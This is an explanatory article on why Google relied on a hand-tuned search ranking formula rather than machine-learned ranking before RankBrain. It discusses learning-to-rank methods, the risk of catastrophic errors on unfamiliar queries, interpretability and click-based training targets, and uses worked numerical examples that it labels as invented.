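# Why Google kept machine-learned models out of search ranking before RankBrain

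## Google's hand-built formula and the 2008 report that a learned model had matched it

Google Search gives each candidate page a score and lists the pages from highest to lowest. For more than a decade, Google's engineers designed and adjusted the scoring formula by hand (hand-built ranking). In machine-learned ranking, or learning to rank, an algorithm learns from examples how to turn measurements of a page into a score. Microsoft and Yahoo adopted machine-learned ranking in the 2000s, but Google largely kept it out of web search until 2015, when it introduced its RankBrain component.

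Outsiders learned of this choice in May 2008, when Anand Rajaraman, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and had co-founded the search company Kosmix, described a conversation with Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, on his blog, Datawocky. Norvig told him that Google's best machine-learned model was as good as the hand-tuned formula, and sometimes better, on the metrics Google used to judge its results, but that Google still used the formula. Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, because the experts who had written the formula believed they could do better than a learned model. The other was the search team's worry that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on searches unlike its training data.

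This account of the post relies on contemporaries who quoted it, mainly the software engineer Greg Linden, who copied out its central passages in *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008). The post was online by 25 May, when ArnoldIT's *Keeping Google AI in Touch with Reality* (2008) drew attention to it. *New Poll* (2008), from the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets, adds that Google ran the learned model in parallel with the formula and got very similar results. Linden's excerpts don't include this detail.

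Norvig was well placed to know how the learned model had scored, but his account of why the ranking team declined to use it is second-hand, because Amit Singhal ran ranking. Norvig was also on leave at the time to update his textbook, according to ArnoldIT's *Prepping for Google's Udi Manber Keynote* (2008). Singhal (2008) recounts in *Introduction to Google Ranking* that he spent a decade as a researcher in information retrieval, the academic field behind search engines, before he joined Google in 2000, and that he had worked on its ranking ever since. He said he preferred a system simple enough for engineers to understand.

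### From a search to a score

Rajaraman described the process in two steps. The search engine first picks out the pages that contain the user's keywords. A very fast algorithm then combines about 200 signals for each page into a score. Each signal is a number that measures one property of the page or of its match to the search. The first step leaves many pages. Search Engine Land quotes Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, as saying that the more recent system uses signals to cut tens of thousands of candidates to several hundred before the next phase of ranking. Google also looked beyond the scores when choosing which results to show. According to a June 2007 *New York Times* article excerpted on the blog Signal v. Noise, it preferred ten diverse results to the ten highest-scoring ones and ran a final check on the first page.

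Google kept the formula secret. Udi Manber, who headed search quality at the company, wrote in *Introduction to Google Search Quality* (2008) that this was to keep competitors from copying it and website owners from gaming it. He said more than a thousand programmer- and scientist-years had gone into the ranking algorithms.

Something of its general shape came out only in 2025, through the US government's antitrust case against Google over search. One exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), contains notes of a conversation in which Nayak opened Google's internal debugging tool and explained the scores on the screen. Google combines its raw signals, of which it has more than 100, into "top-level" signals, and each of these is a weighted sum of logarithms:

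score = w₁ × log(x₁) + w₂ × log(x₂) + … + wₙ × log(xₙ)

Each x is a raw signal and each w is its weight. The notes give this form only for the top-level signals. They mention a grand total, "Final IR", but don't state how the top-level signals combine into it. The notes describe Google's system as of 2025, and the exact 2008 formula is still not public.

The logarithm reduces the effect of large numbers, so going from 10 links to 20 adds as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Adding logarithms also amounts to multiplying the underlying numbers, so a page does best when it is reasonably strong on several signals. In an invented example, the score depends on how often the search words occur on a page (weight 2) and how many links point to the page (weight 1). Page A has 4 occurrences and 100 links, so with natural logarithms it scores 2 × 1.39 + 4.61, or about 7.38. Page B has 8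 occurrences and 30 links and scores about 7.56, so it ranks first. An engineer who thinks A is the better answer can lower the first weight or raise the second, but then has to check how the change affects other searches.

Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim called three ranking signals fundamental, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). The signals are anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks (how long users stayed on a page before returning to the results). Google combines them into a measure of topicality, or how relevant the page is to the search. A separate quality score measures how trustworthy a page is and stays largely the same across searches.

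Kim's account also suggests that "hand-built" is only partly accurate. For each signal, engineers choose a curve and set its thresholds. The curve might be a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from a floor to a ceiling. In the extreme case, someone looks at the data and picks the midpoint manually. For most signals, though, engineers use regression to fit the curve to data on page content, user clicks and human ratings, which is already a modest kind of machine learning. Engineers still decide for themselves which signals to use, what shape each curve should have, and how to add up the results.

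Google's engineers also still had to notice what was wrong. *The perils of tweaking Google by hand* (Linden, 2007) quotes an example from the *Times* article. A search for "French Revolution" returned too many pages about that year's French presidential campaign, in which candidates had talked of policy revolutions, so the engineers gave more weight to pages with the exact phrase. Linden was surprised, because he had assumed that Google's ranking was a giant system that tested and optimized itself. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, replied under the post that machine learning was important at Google but that engineers still needed to tune the existing algorithms and look for new ones.

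### Learning the weights from examples

Older ranking functions had so few inputs, such as word frequency and document length, that people could set the weights by hand, according to *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2017), a set of Stanford University lecture slides. Setting weights for two hundred inputs is much harder, because changing one weight can alter the best setting for the others. Rajaraman thought the problem looked ideal for machine learning, since Google had a manageable number of signals and a great deal of training data.

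A learned ranker is trained on judged examples. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes how Yahoo collected them. Staff drew searches at random from the logs and pooled the top five results from several ranking systems, and professional editors graded each page on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect". Software then computes features (the usual word for signals in this literature) for each pairing of a search with a page. The designer chooses a model, which is a formula with adjustable parameters, and a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's ordering departs from the editors' ordering. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Finally, the designer tests the fitted model on judged searches not used in training.

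Microsoft's RankNet, which Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced, learns from pairs of pages. If the model gives two pages the scores sᵢ and sⱼ for the same search, RankNet reads the gap between them as a probability that the first page belongs above the second:

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

When two pages have equal scores, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being the better one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring page's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Once human judges have decided which page is better, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct order.

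Suppose the judges preferred page A to page B in the example above. The formula scores A at 7.38 and B at 7.56, so it gives the correct order a probability of only 0.45, and the loss is 0.79. One training step (with a step size of 0.1) lowers the weight on word occurrences from 2 to about 1.96 and raises the weight on links from 1 to about 1.07, which increases the probability to 0.48. A second step puts A ahead. The formula is still a weighted sum of logarithms, but an algorithm has now set the weights. This is fairly close to real practice. Burges and colleagues also replaced counts with their logarithms, and they tested a linear version of RankNet alongside a small neural network.

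Their data came from a commercial search engine and covered 17,004 searches, each with up to 1,000 pages, and 569 features. They trained on about 3.5 million pairs. They compared systems using NDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Each page in the top 15 earns 2^r − 1 points for a rating of r, so the top rating of 5 is worth 31 points and a rating of 1 is worth one. NDCG divides those points by the logarithm of one plus the page's position, so a page in fifteenth place counts a quarter as much as it would in first. It then scales the total against a perfect ordering. On the test searches, the neural version of RankNet scored 0.488 and the linear version 0.477, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best of the older learning methods in the comparison scored 0.460.

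In Microsoft's *RankNet*, Chris Burges, the paper's lead author, recalls that the company's researchers and web search team began a joint effort in 2004 and shipped three generations of learned rankers over the next several years. The last of them, LambdaMART, uses large collections of decision trees. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) reports that a group of LambdaMART models won the main track of Yahoo's public ranking contest that year. Yahoo used learned rankers too, and Chapelle and Chang explain that the 36,000 searches it released for the contest were part of the set on which it trained its own search engine. The Russian search engine Yandex released an internal ranking dataset for a competition in 2009, which suggests that it also used learned ranking but does not establish what its live system ran.

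Google was therefore the exception among the large search engines, though its rivals' published results do not show that it was wrong. Burges and colleagues compared RankNet with other learned rankers, and the system it replaced at Microsoft was also trained, though restricted to linear formulas. Chapelle and Chang report an NDCG of 0.759 for a simple learned ranker against 0.732 for a text-matching formula, but that formula was a single feature. *Beyond PageRank*, a 2006 Microsoft paper, used RankNet to order pages without reference to any search. The model put 67.3 percent of pairs in the right order, against 56.7 percent for PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance. But PageRank was by then one signal among many at Google. None of these tests compared a learned model with a complete formula that specialists had refined for years. Norvig's remark concerned such a test,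 in which the two performed about equally well.

### How Google judged its results

The meaning of the tie between the learned model and the hand-built formula depends on how quality was measured. Google pays people, called raters, to judge search results against its written guidelines, and combines their judgments into an IS ("information satisfaction") score from 0 to 100. The quoted parts of Rajaraman's post refer only to "results quality metrics", so it is not certain that Norvig meant this score.

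That September, Scott Huffman, who led search evaluation at Google, described the wider procedure in *Search evaluation at Google* (Huffman, 2008). Raters sometimes saw a whole page of results, alone or side by side with an alternative, and sometimes graded a single result. Google also ran live experiments, in which a small fraction of searches received results from a different version of the ranking while the evaluators watched what users clicked. Google launched more than 450 improvements to search in 2007 and evaluated each one.

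Rajaraman had returned to the subject in June with a second post, "How Google Measures Search Quality". Norvig had told him that Google collected plenty of data on users' behaviour, but that these measures changed only slightly or not at all when Google tried a new ranking model, according to the passage reproduced in SEO Book's *Google Does Not Directly Use Search Usage Data in Relevancy Algorithms*. Rajaraman suggested that people trust Google and click on the first result regardless, and that they do not know when a better page is ranked too low for them to see. If the best page on diabetes in pregnancy is on the fourth page of results, for example, most users will never learn that it exists. Google therefore relied on raters, he wrote, and did not use such data to tune its ranking.

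Daniel Tunkelang, a search specialist, summarized the post in *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008) and found this claim hard to believe, because Google had so many users to learn from. A reader replied that clicks may show whether to swap the second and third results, but never whether the twelfth belongs in second place, because few people look that far down. Later evidence supports Tunkelang's doubt better than it supports the claim that Google ignored the data. Huffman's live experiments counted clicks within months of the post, and Kim later listed clicks among the fundamental signals. Everything Google has published is consistent with the narrower claim that raters supplied the standard for comparing rankings.

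Google received many millions of searches every day that it had never seen before and would never see again. Raters could judge only a sample, so the evaluators relied on representative samples and statistics, and the choice of sample could change the result. Huffman describes a proposal by Google's engineers to treat more words as synonyms, which looked quite positive on a plain sample of the affected searches. When the evaluators gave more weight to the searches where users would notice the difference most, they found that the change went much too far. In Chinese, it treated "small" and "big" as synonyms. A learned model could match the formula on this kind of average and still return very different pages for particular searches, where the search team expected problems.

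## Whether learned rankers fail badly on unfamiliar searches

Google's search team feared that a learned model might make catastrophic errors, meaning pages of results that were badly wrong, not just slightly worse than they could be. According to Norvig, the team also believed that the hand-built formula was less prone to such errors.

### How an average can hide ruined searches

Training reduces a model's errors only on a set of past searches, so two models that fit those searches equally well can disagree widely about a search unlike any of them. Statisticians call one version of this problem covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the inputs and the right answer stays the same. Most models only approximate that relation locally, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, and the best approximation for one mix of inputs is usually not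 the best for another.

Suppose a page's usefulness equals the natural logarithm of the number of links pointing to it, and every page in the training data has between 1 and 10 links. A straight line through the two ends of that range is off by at most about 0.6 within it. If an unfamiliar search brings up a page with 1,000 links, the true value is 6.9, but the line gives 256, enough to outweigh every other signal. Decision trees, which Microsoft's later rankers used, would underestimate the page instead. Their thresholds come from the training data, so a page with 1,000 links gets no more credit for them than a page with 10.

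In another invented example, the formula and the learned model each rank results for 100,000 searches, with quality scored from 0 to 1. The formula scores 0.70 on every search. The learned model scores 0.72 on 99,900 of them and 0 on the other 100. Its average is 0.719, which is higher than the formula's even though it fails completely on one search in a thousand. Its average would stay higher until it failed on nearly 2,800 searches. If raters judged a random sample of 1,000 searches, there would be a 37 percent chance that the sample included none of the 100 failures.

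Whether the formula is the better choice here depends on how much a ruined search matters. Users would easily notice a useless page, but few would notice a gain of 0.02. *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk* contrasts investors, who can accept a bad holding if their total return is acceptable, with search users, who may abandon a service of uneven quality even when its average quality is better than its competitors'.

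### The replies in 2008

Rajaraman asked whether anyone could trust a learned model to fly an aircraft, drive a car or trade shares if Google would not trust one to rank search results. KDnuggets passed the question on to its readers.

One reader who commented on *Machines versus humans at Google* argued that Google's formula was already machine learning because people had taught the computer what to do. That stretches the term, though the fitted curves Kim described make the claim partly true. Another reader found it strange that Google's executives advocated huge amounts of data and learning but the company did not apply them to ranking.

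In KDnuggets' 2008 poll *Can Machine Learning be Trusted*, 45 percent of the 92 voters chose "only under some conditions", 22 percent "never" and 20 percent "eventually for all domains", while 14 percent didn't know. The voters were self-selected readers of a data-mining newsletter, and the comments are more useful than the count. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that people already trusted learned models where errors did little harm, as in reading handwritten zip codes. He thought testing on held-out data was not enough, and he wanted models that could detect the limits of their competence and pass difficult cases to a person. Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, the newsletter's editor, suggested adding an algorithm that would detect inputs very different from the training data and switch to a simpler backup method. Under his scheme, Google could have used the learned model for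 ordinary searches and kept the formula for unusual ones.

Dietterich's point about the consequences of errors also weakens Rajaraman's comparison. A bad page of results does far less harm than a crashed aircraft, but a search engine has to accept anything that anyone types. Google's reluctance is therefore weak evidence about machines that work in a narrower range of conditions, where designers can test more of the situations that will arise. Whether learned models fail badly in unfamiliar conditions is still a research question, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out an agenda for studying it.

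### Whether hand-built formulas fail less badly

The search team's argument also requires the formula to do better on unfamiliar searches, and there is some reason to think it would. According to call notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Nayak explained that Google designs its signals to affect ranking monotonically, meaning that a higher value always pushes the score in the same direction. Logarithms and S-shaped curves also damp extreme values, so an engineer can predict roughly how the formula will treat a page unlike any before it. But the designers of a learned model can limit the shape of its function in the same ways and get the same protection. Burges and colleagues, for instance, took logarithms of their counts before training RankNet.

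Predictable errors can still be large. Google's Anchor signal judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, and advertisers built large websites full of useless content to attract search traffic and show ads, so Google's engineers had to develop new signals. Kim recalled that these "content farms" paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic, which gave Google "a huge problem". According to notes of his call, which the U.S. Department of Justice also published, he had started Google's page-quality team 17 years earlier, around the time content farms appeared. The team therefore began in about 2008, the year of Norvig's remark. Google's Panda update, aimed at low-quality sites, followed in February 2011 and reportedly affected almost 12 percent of search results.

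Content farms were a change in the web rather than a new kind of search, and a learned model that relied on the same links would probably have ranked them too highly as well. But the episode shows that a hand-built formula can fail outside the conditions it was designed for, because the assumption that links indicate quality failed on many searches at once.

Nayak also mentioned reports that Google had returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for "did the Holocaust occur". The notes give no date for this catastrophic error, but it appears to have happened in December 2016, more than a year after RankBrain arrived, so it is poor evidence about the ranking that Norvig described.

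### Training a ranker to avoid losses

Researchers at Microsoft later worked on the same danger. In *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization*, Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012) observed that new ranking models often improved average performance while making many individual searches worse. They changed the training objective to penalize such losses. Their models made significantly fewer of the worst errors, and their average performance was on par with that of the best rankers of the time.

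The three researchers described the method in a Microsoft patent application, *Optimizing a Ranker for a Risk-Oriented Objective* (2013), whose stated aim was a ranker that avoids "catastrophic" errors in the eyes of users. They reasoned that people remember extremely poor results. One version of the training objective is:

T(α) = average score − α × average loss

The loss on a search is how far the new ranker falls below a baseline ranker, or zero if it does at least as well. The baseline could be the search engine's previous ranker or a competitor's. The designer chooses α, and a higher value makes the ranker more cautious.

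In the invented example, with the formula as the baseline, the learned model's average loss is 0.0007. It would keep its lead until α passed 27, because even a total failure adds little to the average loss when it is so rare. Bennett and colleagues also proposed looking only at the lowest-scoring searches, by analogy with conditional value at risk, a measure of investment risk. This exposes the problem, because the learned model averages 0 on its worst 0.1 percent of searches, while the formula averages 0.70.

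Losses can be much more frequent in real systems. *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* recounts that TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations, included a risk-sensitive task in its 2013 Web track. TREC's *msr-alpha5* records the results over 50 search topics of one entry that used query expansion, which adds related words to a search. On a measure that rewards putting relevant pages near the top for several possible meanings of a search, the entry beat the baseline by 0.0110 on average. With α set to 1 it fell behind by 0.0175, and with α at 5 by 0.1314. Its designers had optimized it for an α of 5, so optimizing the entry to avoid losses did not guarantee that it would. These results are for query expansion, not a learned ranker, but they show how a small average gain can hide substantial losses.

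Risk-sensitive training can only penalize losses on searches in the training data, so it handles rare failures on familiar kinds of search better than failures on new kinds. One side effect may help with both. Bennett and colleagues reported that rankers trained this way gave more weight to features that indicate how much data the other features are based on. Such a ranker could rely less on clicks when few people had typed the search before.

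### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar data

Most published tests compare learned rankers with BM25, a hand-built formula that scores a page by how often the search words occur in it, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for the page's length. Nayak described Google's traditional ranking as in the style of BM25, but Google added links, clicks and other signals, so BM25 alone is a weak substitute for Google's whole formula.

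In *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counted a search as a failure when a ranker put nothing relevant in its top ten. BM25 failed on 55.6 percent of 5,193 searches from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection. LambdaMART, which combined 28 hand-designed features, failed on 50.1 percent, and a ranker based on Google's language model BERT failed on 42.5 percent. Three neural models without BERT's prior training on general text failed on 69 to 79 percent. These rates are high partly because each search had only one page marked as relevant. BM25 had the fewest failures on a separate set of 250 searches over news articles, at 8.0 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for LambdaMART and 9.2 percent for the BERT ranker.

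LambdaMART is probably the closest of these to the model Google had in 2008, and its results give little support to the search team's fear. Rankers with better averages also tended to have fewer bad failures, the opposite of the invented example. But these searches came from the same collections as the training data. Wu and colleagues also tested new query types by dividing MS MARCO into questions about locations, numbers, people, descriptions and entities, and measuring how far a ranker's score dropped on a type missing from its training. Across their five robustness tests, which also covered new document collections and deliberate manipulation, neural models were less robust than the alternatives in most cases, though some of them did best on two of the five.

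Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of unfamiliar material in *BEIR*. They tested existing systems, most of them trained on MS MARCO, on 18 other datasets with no further training. These datasets included biomedical papers, tweets, news, financial questions and arguments. They measured quality with NDCG over the first ten results. The table shows the seven systems that were trained on MS MARCO and not adapted to the new datasets. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

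| System | How it ranks | Score on MS MARCO | Average on the 18 other datasets, relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words by formula | 0.228 | baseline |
| Re-ranker | Reads search and text together, reorders BM25's top 100 | 0.413 | +11% |
| ColBERT | Compares embeddings word by word | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| docT5query | Adds likely searches to each text, then applies BM25 | 0.338 | +1.6% |
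| TAS-B | Compares one embedding per text | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| ANCE | Compares one embedding per text | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| SPARTA | Learns how strongly words match | 0.351 | −20.3% |
| DeepCT | Learns how much each word matters | 0.296 | −27.9% |

All seven learned rankers beat BM25 on familiar data, but four did worse than BM25 on unfamiliar data. TAS-B was nearly the best on MS MARCO, but it scored 0.162 on a set of searches for arguments, where BM25 scored 0.367. It also favored very short texts when searching a collection of COVID-19 papers. The median length of the texts in its top ten was about 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE.

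The re-ranker is the main exception to the pattern. This learned model beat BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets, but it did so by reordering the results of BM25, which is hand-built. On an ordinary processor it took about 6 seconds per search, compared with 20 milliseconds for BM25. Nothing like it existed in 2008.

BEIR also somewhat overstated the failures. The people who built many of its datasets had used word matching to find the texts for judges to grade, and the scoring treated ungraded texts as irrelevant. When Thakur and colleagues graded 980 pairs of searches and texts that had not been graded in the COVID-19 collection, the neural model ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while BM25's rose only from 0.656 to 0.668. BEIR reports averages for each dataset, so it shows how well learned rankers perform on a new subject but not how often they fail badly on individual searches.

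### Language models and new searches

Large language models are trained on text about almost every subject, so it is harder to say which searches fall outside their training data. It is also harder to test how they handle such searches, because the test questions may have been in the training data. RankGPT's developers built a test set called NovelEval from information later than GPT-4's training data, according to *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (2025). *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) introduced FutureQueryEval, a set of searches absent from the models' training data up to May 2025, arguing that many claims of superior performance lacked rigorous support because the tests were contaminated.

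Recent results on transfer are better than most of those in BEIR. *LRanker* (2026) describes a language-model ranker that was trained on data about toys and then ranked video games and software without further training. It beat the strongest specialized competitor by roughly 20 percent on video games and by 11 percent on software. However, the test covered product recommendation and did not include anything like Google's full formula. BEIR's finding that word matching usually transfers better than learned ranking therefore describes most neural rankers of 2021, but it is no longer a safe assumption about learned rankers in general.

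Learned rankers that transfer better on average can still fail on individual searches. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a product-search case in which "purple dress for women" and "women purple dress" produced entirely different top three results. Researchers are still devising ways to measure such weaknesses. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (2025) proposes a score for how badly a ranking performs on the share of a search's possible meanings that it serves worst. Nayak said in 2025 that RankEmbed, one of Google's neural signals, was strong on common searches but could perform poorly on tail queries, the searches that people type rarely or have never typed before.

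## Why Google's engineers wanted a ranking they could understand and repair

Pandu Nayak, who joined Google in November 2004 and later led its search quality team, gave a different reason for the hand-built ranking when he testified for the company in October 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023), he said that Google Search made little use of machine learning in his first decade there because of a "deeply philosophical position" that engineers must understand in detail how their systems work. When things went wrong, as they "reliably" did, engineers who understood the system could find the cause and fix it. Until 2015, they let algorithms learn some parameters, but only in functions they could still understand.

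This argument holds even if the learned model is no worse at anything, unlike the fear of catastrophic errors. Norvig had reported that the two systems performed about equally well, and it is reasonable to prefer the one that is easier to repair. A formula that engineers can improve every week may also become better than a model that was equally good at the start.

Nayak was speaking as Google's witness, and his account suited Google's case. When Google's lawyer asked whether the volume of user data determined the quality of its results, he answered that it was only one piece. But Google had described its ranking in similar terms long before the lawsuit. In 2017, after the period he described, Google still didn't want machine learning in search that it couldn't debug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not All Google Search Algorithms Are Suitable For Machine Learning*.

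### What Singhal said himself

In July 2008, two months after Rajaraman's post, Singhal listed "keep it simple" as one of three principles of Google's ranking. He wrote that engineers understood exactly why a page ranked where it did for a given search. They made about ten ranking changes a week, and simplicity was a big consideration in each.

Another of Singhal's principles was "no manual intervention". Google acted against spam and illegal material, but its staff did not otherwise move individual results up or down. If a search returned a bad page, they had to repair the algorithm. Singhal thought this was good, because a broken search often came from a weakness that affected a whole class of searches. But to repair the algorithm, the engineers had to be able to find that weakness.

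Singhal repeated these ideas in *This stuff is tough* (2010), the day after news broke that the European Commission had opened a preliminary inquiry into complaints about Google. The inquiry gave him a reason to stress that nobody arranged the results by hand. His team was still making one or two changes a day, and at least 20 percent of each day's searches were new to Google.

Neither post mentions machine learning. The claim that Singhal opposed it comes mainly from Edmond Lau, a former engineer on Google's search team. Lau wrote on Quora that Singhal had a philosophical bias against using machine learning in ranking. He explained that it is hard to tell why a learned system ranks one result above another, and hard to make it give a particular signal more weight. *Wired* repeated his account in February 2016, when Singhal was about to leave Google.

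The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* likewise reported that Singhal hesitated to use machine learning more widely because it could be unpredictable and opaque. The article gives no source for this and quotes *Wired* on a related point, so its report may not be independent evidence. Lau's explanation fits what Singhal wrote about simplicity, but the word "bias" is Lau's.

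Singhal's training may also have mattered. In *谷歌排序背后的技术*, the Chinese version of his second post on ranking, Singhal (2008) traced Google's core technology to information retrieval. That field was then nearly 50 years old and had long ranked documents by statistics such as word frequency.

### How engineers shape a signal

According to the call notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, Kim said that almost every Google signal was still hand-crafted in 2025, apart from RankBrain and a later neural signal called DeepRank. Engineers shape these signals with curves such as the sigmoid, which commonly has this form:

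s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the raw measurement, m is the midpoint at which the output reaches 0.5, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose x is the number of websites that link to a page, m is 20 and k is 0.2. A page with 10 linking sites gets 0.12 and a page with 30 gets 0.88. Pages with 100 and 1,000 both get almost exactly 1, so a spammer gains nothing from the last 900 links. If engineers discover that spammers can easily obtain 30 links, they can move the midpoint to 50, and the page with 30 drops to 0.02. (These numbers are invented, as Google keeps its curves secret.)

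Engineers use regression to fit most signals. In this example, regression would set m and k, and an engineer could still plot the curve and move it afterward. Kim said engineers can also change how a signal responds to unusual cases, for example after a bad result attracts public attention.

Hand-built and learned ranking therefore differ in degree, depending on how many numbers an algorithm sets at once and whether an engineer can still say what each one does. Search Engine Roundtable's *More On How Google Uses Machine Learning In Google Search* (2021) reported that Google's search spokesman John Mueller, when asked whether Google used machine learning to adjust the weights of its signals, said it depended on the signal.

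### Repairing a bad result

Nayak demonstrated Google's debugging tool on the search "james allan umass". According to the call notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, the tool showed how Google had interpreted the search, for instance by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts". It listed the ten results in a table, with each page's score on every top-level signal and its total score. Engineers could also compare any two results signal by signal.

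In an invented example, raters prefer page B to page A, but Google ranks A first. The score is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of three equally weighted signals.

| | Topicality | Quality | Clicks | Total | Total with click weight of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 8 (log 3) | 2 (log 1) | 4 (log 2) | 6 | 4.5 |
| Page B | 4 (log 2) | 8 (log 3) | 1 (log 0) | 5 | 5 |

The table shows the engineer that page A ranks first because of clicks. Without them, B would lead 5 to 4. B leads at any click weight below 0.5, and at 0.25 it leads by half a point.

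The engineer can also predict the change's other effects. Because Google's signals are monotonic, extra clicks still help a page even when their weight is only 0.25. Two pages with equal clicks keep their order. If two pages change places, the one with fewer clicks must have moved up.

The repair could still make other searches worse. Suppose that on another search the right answer is page C, with topicality 4, quality 4 and clicks 16. Its score of 8 beats the 7 scored by page D, which has topicality 8, quality 16 and clicks 1. With the lower click weight, C's score falls to 5 and D wins. Because the repair fixes one search and breaks another, the engineer would need raters' judgments on a large sample to find out which kind of search is more common. A narrower repair, such as reducing the effect of clicks only on low-quality pages, might fix the first search without making the second worse,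 but it would make the formula more complicated.

A neural model has no such table. Each of its units combines several inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, a unit might subtract the quality score from the click score and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. One more point in the click score would raise this unit's output for page A from 1 to 2 but leave it at zero for page B. A large network has many thousands of connected units and no single click weight that an engineer could reduce. Engineers can retrain the network on examples of the failure, but retraining adjusts many parameters together and may reorder the results of unrelated searches.

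### Why clicks are a poor training target

A learned ranker also needs a signal to learn from. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, an engineering guide, advises teams to design metrics before deciding what a learned system will do. Clicks are an obvious choice of signal for a search engine because users supply enormous numbers of them for free.

People click on sensational headlines even when the pages are poor. Nayak testified in the US District Court for the District of Columbia that a ranking that simply followed clicks would probably promote clickbait. He described page quality as "a little anticorrelated with clicks". Small improvements in quality tended to make Google's live experiments look worse, because users still went looking for the clickbait that Google had moved down. He believed that better quality was good for users in the long term. A model trained only to win clicks would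 tend to undo those improvements.

Clicks also depend on where Google places a page. One early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked it. Nayak explained in the notes from the U.S. Department of Justice that the first result for "currency conversion" might be reasonable without being better than the second, yet this signal would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer modified the signal to account for position.

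Suppose users click the first result 30 percent of the time and the second 15 percent, while an average page would get 35 percent in first place and 10 percent in second. The first result then gets 0.86 times its expected clicks and the second gets 1.5 times. Such a correction would make the second page look better, even though it gets half as many clicks.

Older pages have had more time to collect clicks, so relying on clicks can make results stale. Rare searches produce few clicks, so a handful of careless ones can skew the data. Website owners can also manipulate clicks.

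Google still used clicks heavily. Its Navboost signal, which dates from around 2005, stores what users clicked for every search in the previous 13 months, as Nayak confirmed under cross-examination (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). But Google could balance Navboost against page quality and other signals, so it could use clicks as an input to the ranking without making them the standard of success.

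None of this rules out machine-learned ranking, because designers can train a model on raters' judgments instead. Yahoo did this. Frédéric Dubut of Microsoft's Bing search engine said his team wanted to rank pages in the order that people following its guidelines would choose, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing*. Google also had raters, and by 2023 it employed about 16,000 of them and gave them 160 pages of guidelines.

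Towards Data Science's *When to use a machine learned vs. score-based search ranker* argues that a badly chosen target does less damage to a hand-built score than to a learned model, because the score's designers also rely on reason and intuition. But it also argues that with a good target, learning from data usually produces more relevant results than intuition does.

### The case against the hand-built ranking

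Norvig's other explanation, quoted in *Machines versus humans at Google*, was hubris. It is hard to dismiss because Singhal was partly judging his own work when he considered whether a learned model should replace the formula. He had rewritten the Google founders' original algorithm, as the search journalist Danny Sullivan recounts in MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves*. Nayak's word "philosophical" also suggests a conviction more than a finding, and neither he nor Kim cited any measurement of how quickly engineers could repair the two kinds of system.

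Hand-built rankings can become complex too. In *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?*, Dandekar drew on his work as an engineer and manager at Bing from 2007 to 2013. He expected that Google's ranking had grown more complex through long periods of small improvements, with sudden drops in complexity when machine learning replaced complicated hand-written rules. According to Towards Data Science, even a good engineer may need months to understand all the intuitions behind an old formula.

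Google had this problem with the search engine for its own staff, which has more than 130,000 weekly users. Before Google switched this engine to machine learning, its engineers adjusted hundreds of weights, a process that Google Cloud called laborious. Staff searches differ from web searches, where many site owners try to manipulate the results, but the example shows that a formula with hundreds of readable parts can still be hard to maintain.

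Google's advertising business, meanwhile, used machine learning heavily. *How Google Determines Which Ads You See* explains that Google's 2013 paper on ad ranking used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that sums weighted features and passes the total through a sigmoid. Every word in an ad could be a feature, so there were far too many weights to set by hand.

Google was therefore willing to trust learned models with its main source of income. But ads are an easier case than web search. Advertisers usually pay when someone clicks, so a click is very close to what Google wants to predict. In web search, a click may only mean that the headline was tempting.

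A learned model can also have readable weights, as do logistic regression and the linear version of Microsoft's RankNet, which did about as well as the neural one. Google could have let an algorithm set the weights of its formula and kept the debugging table. Wanting readability is therefore a good reason to avoid a neural network, but a weaker reason to avoid learned weights altogether. Even readable weights can be hard to interpret, though, because signals often overlap. A page with many links also tends to have many clicks, and training may give one of these signals a negative weight to compensate for the other.

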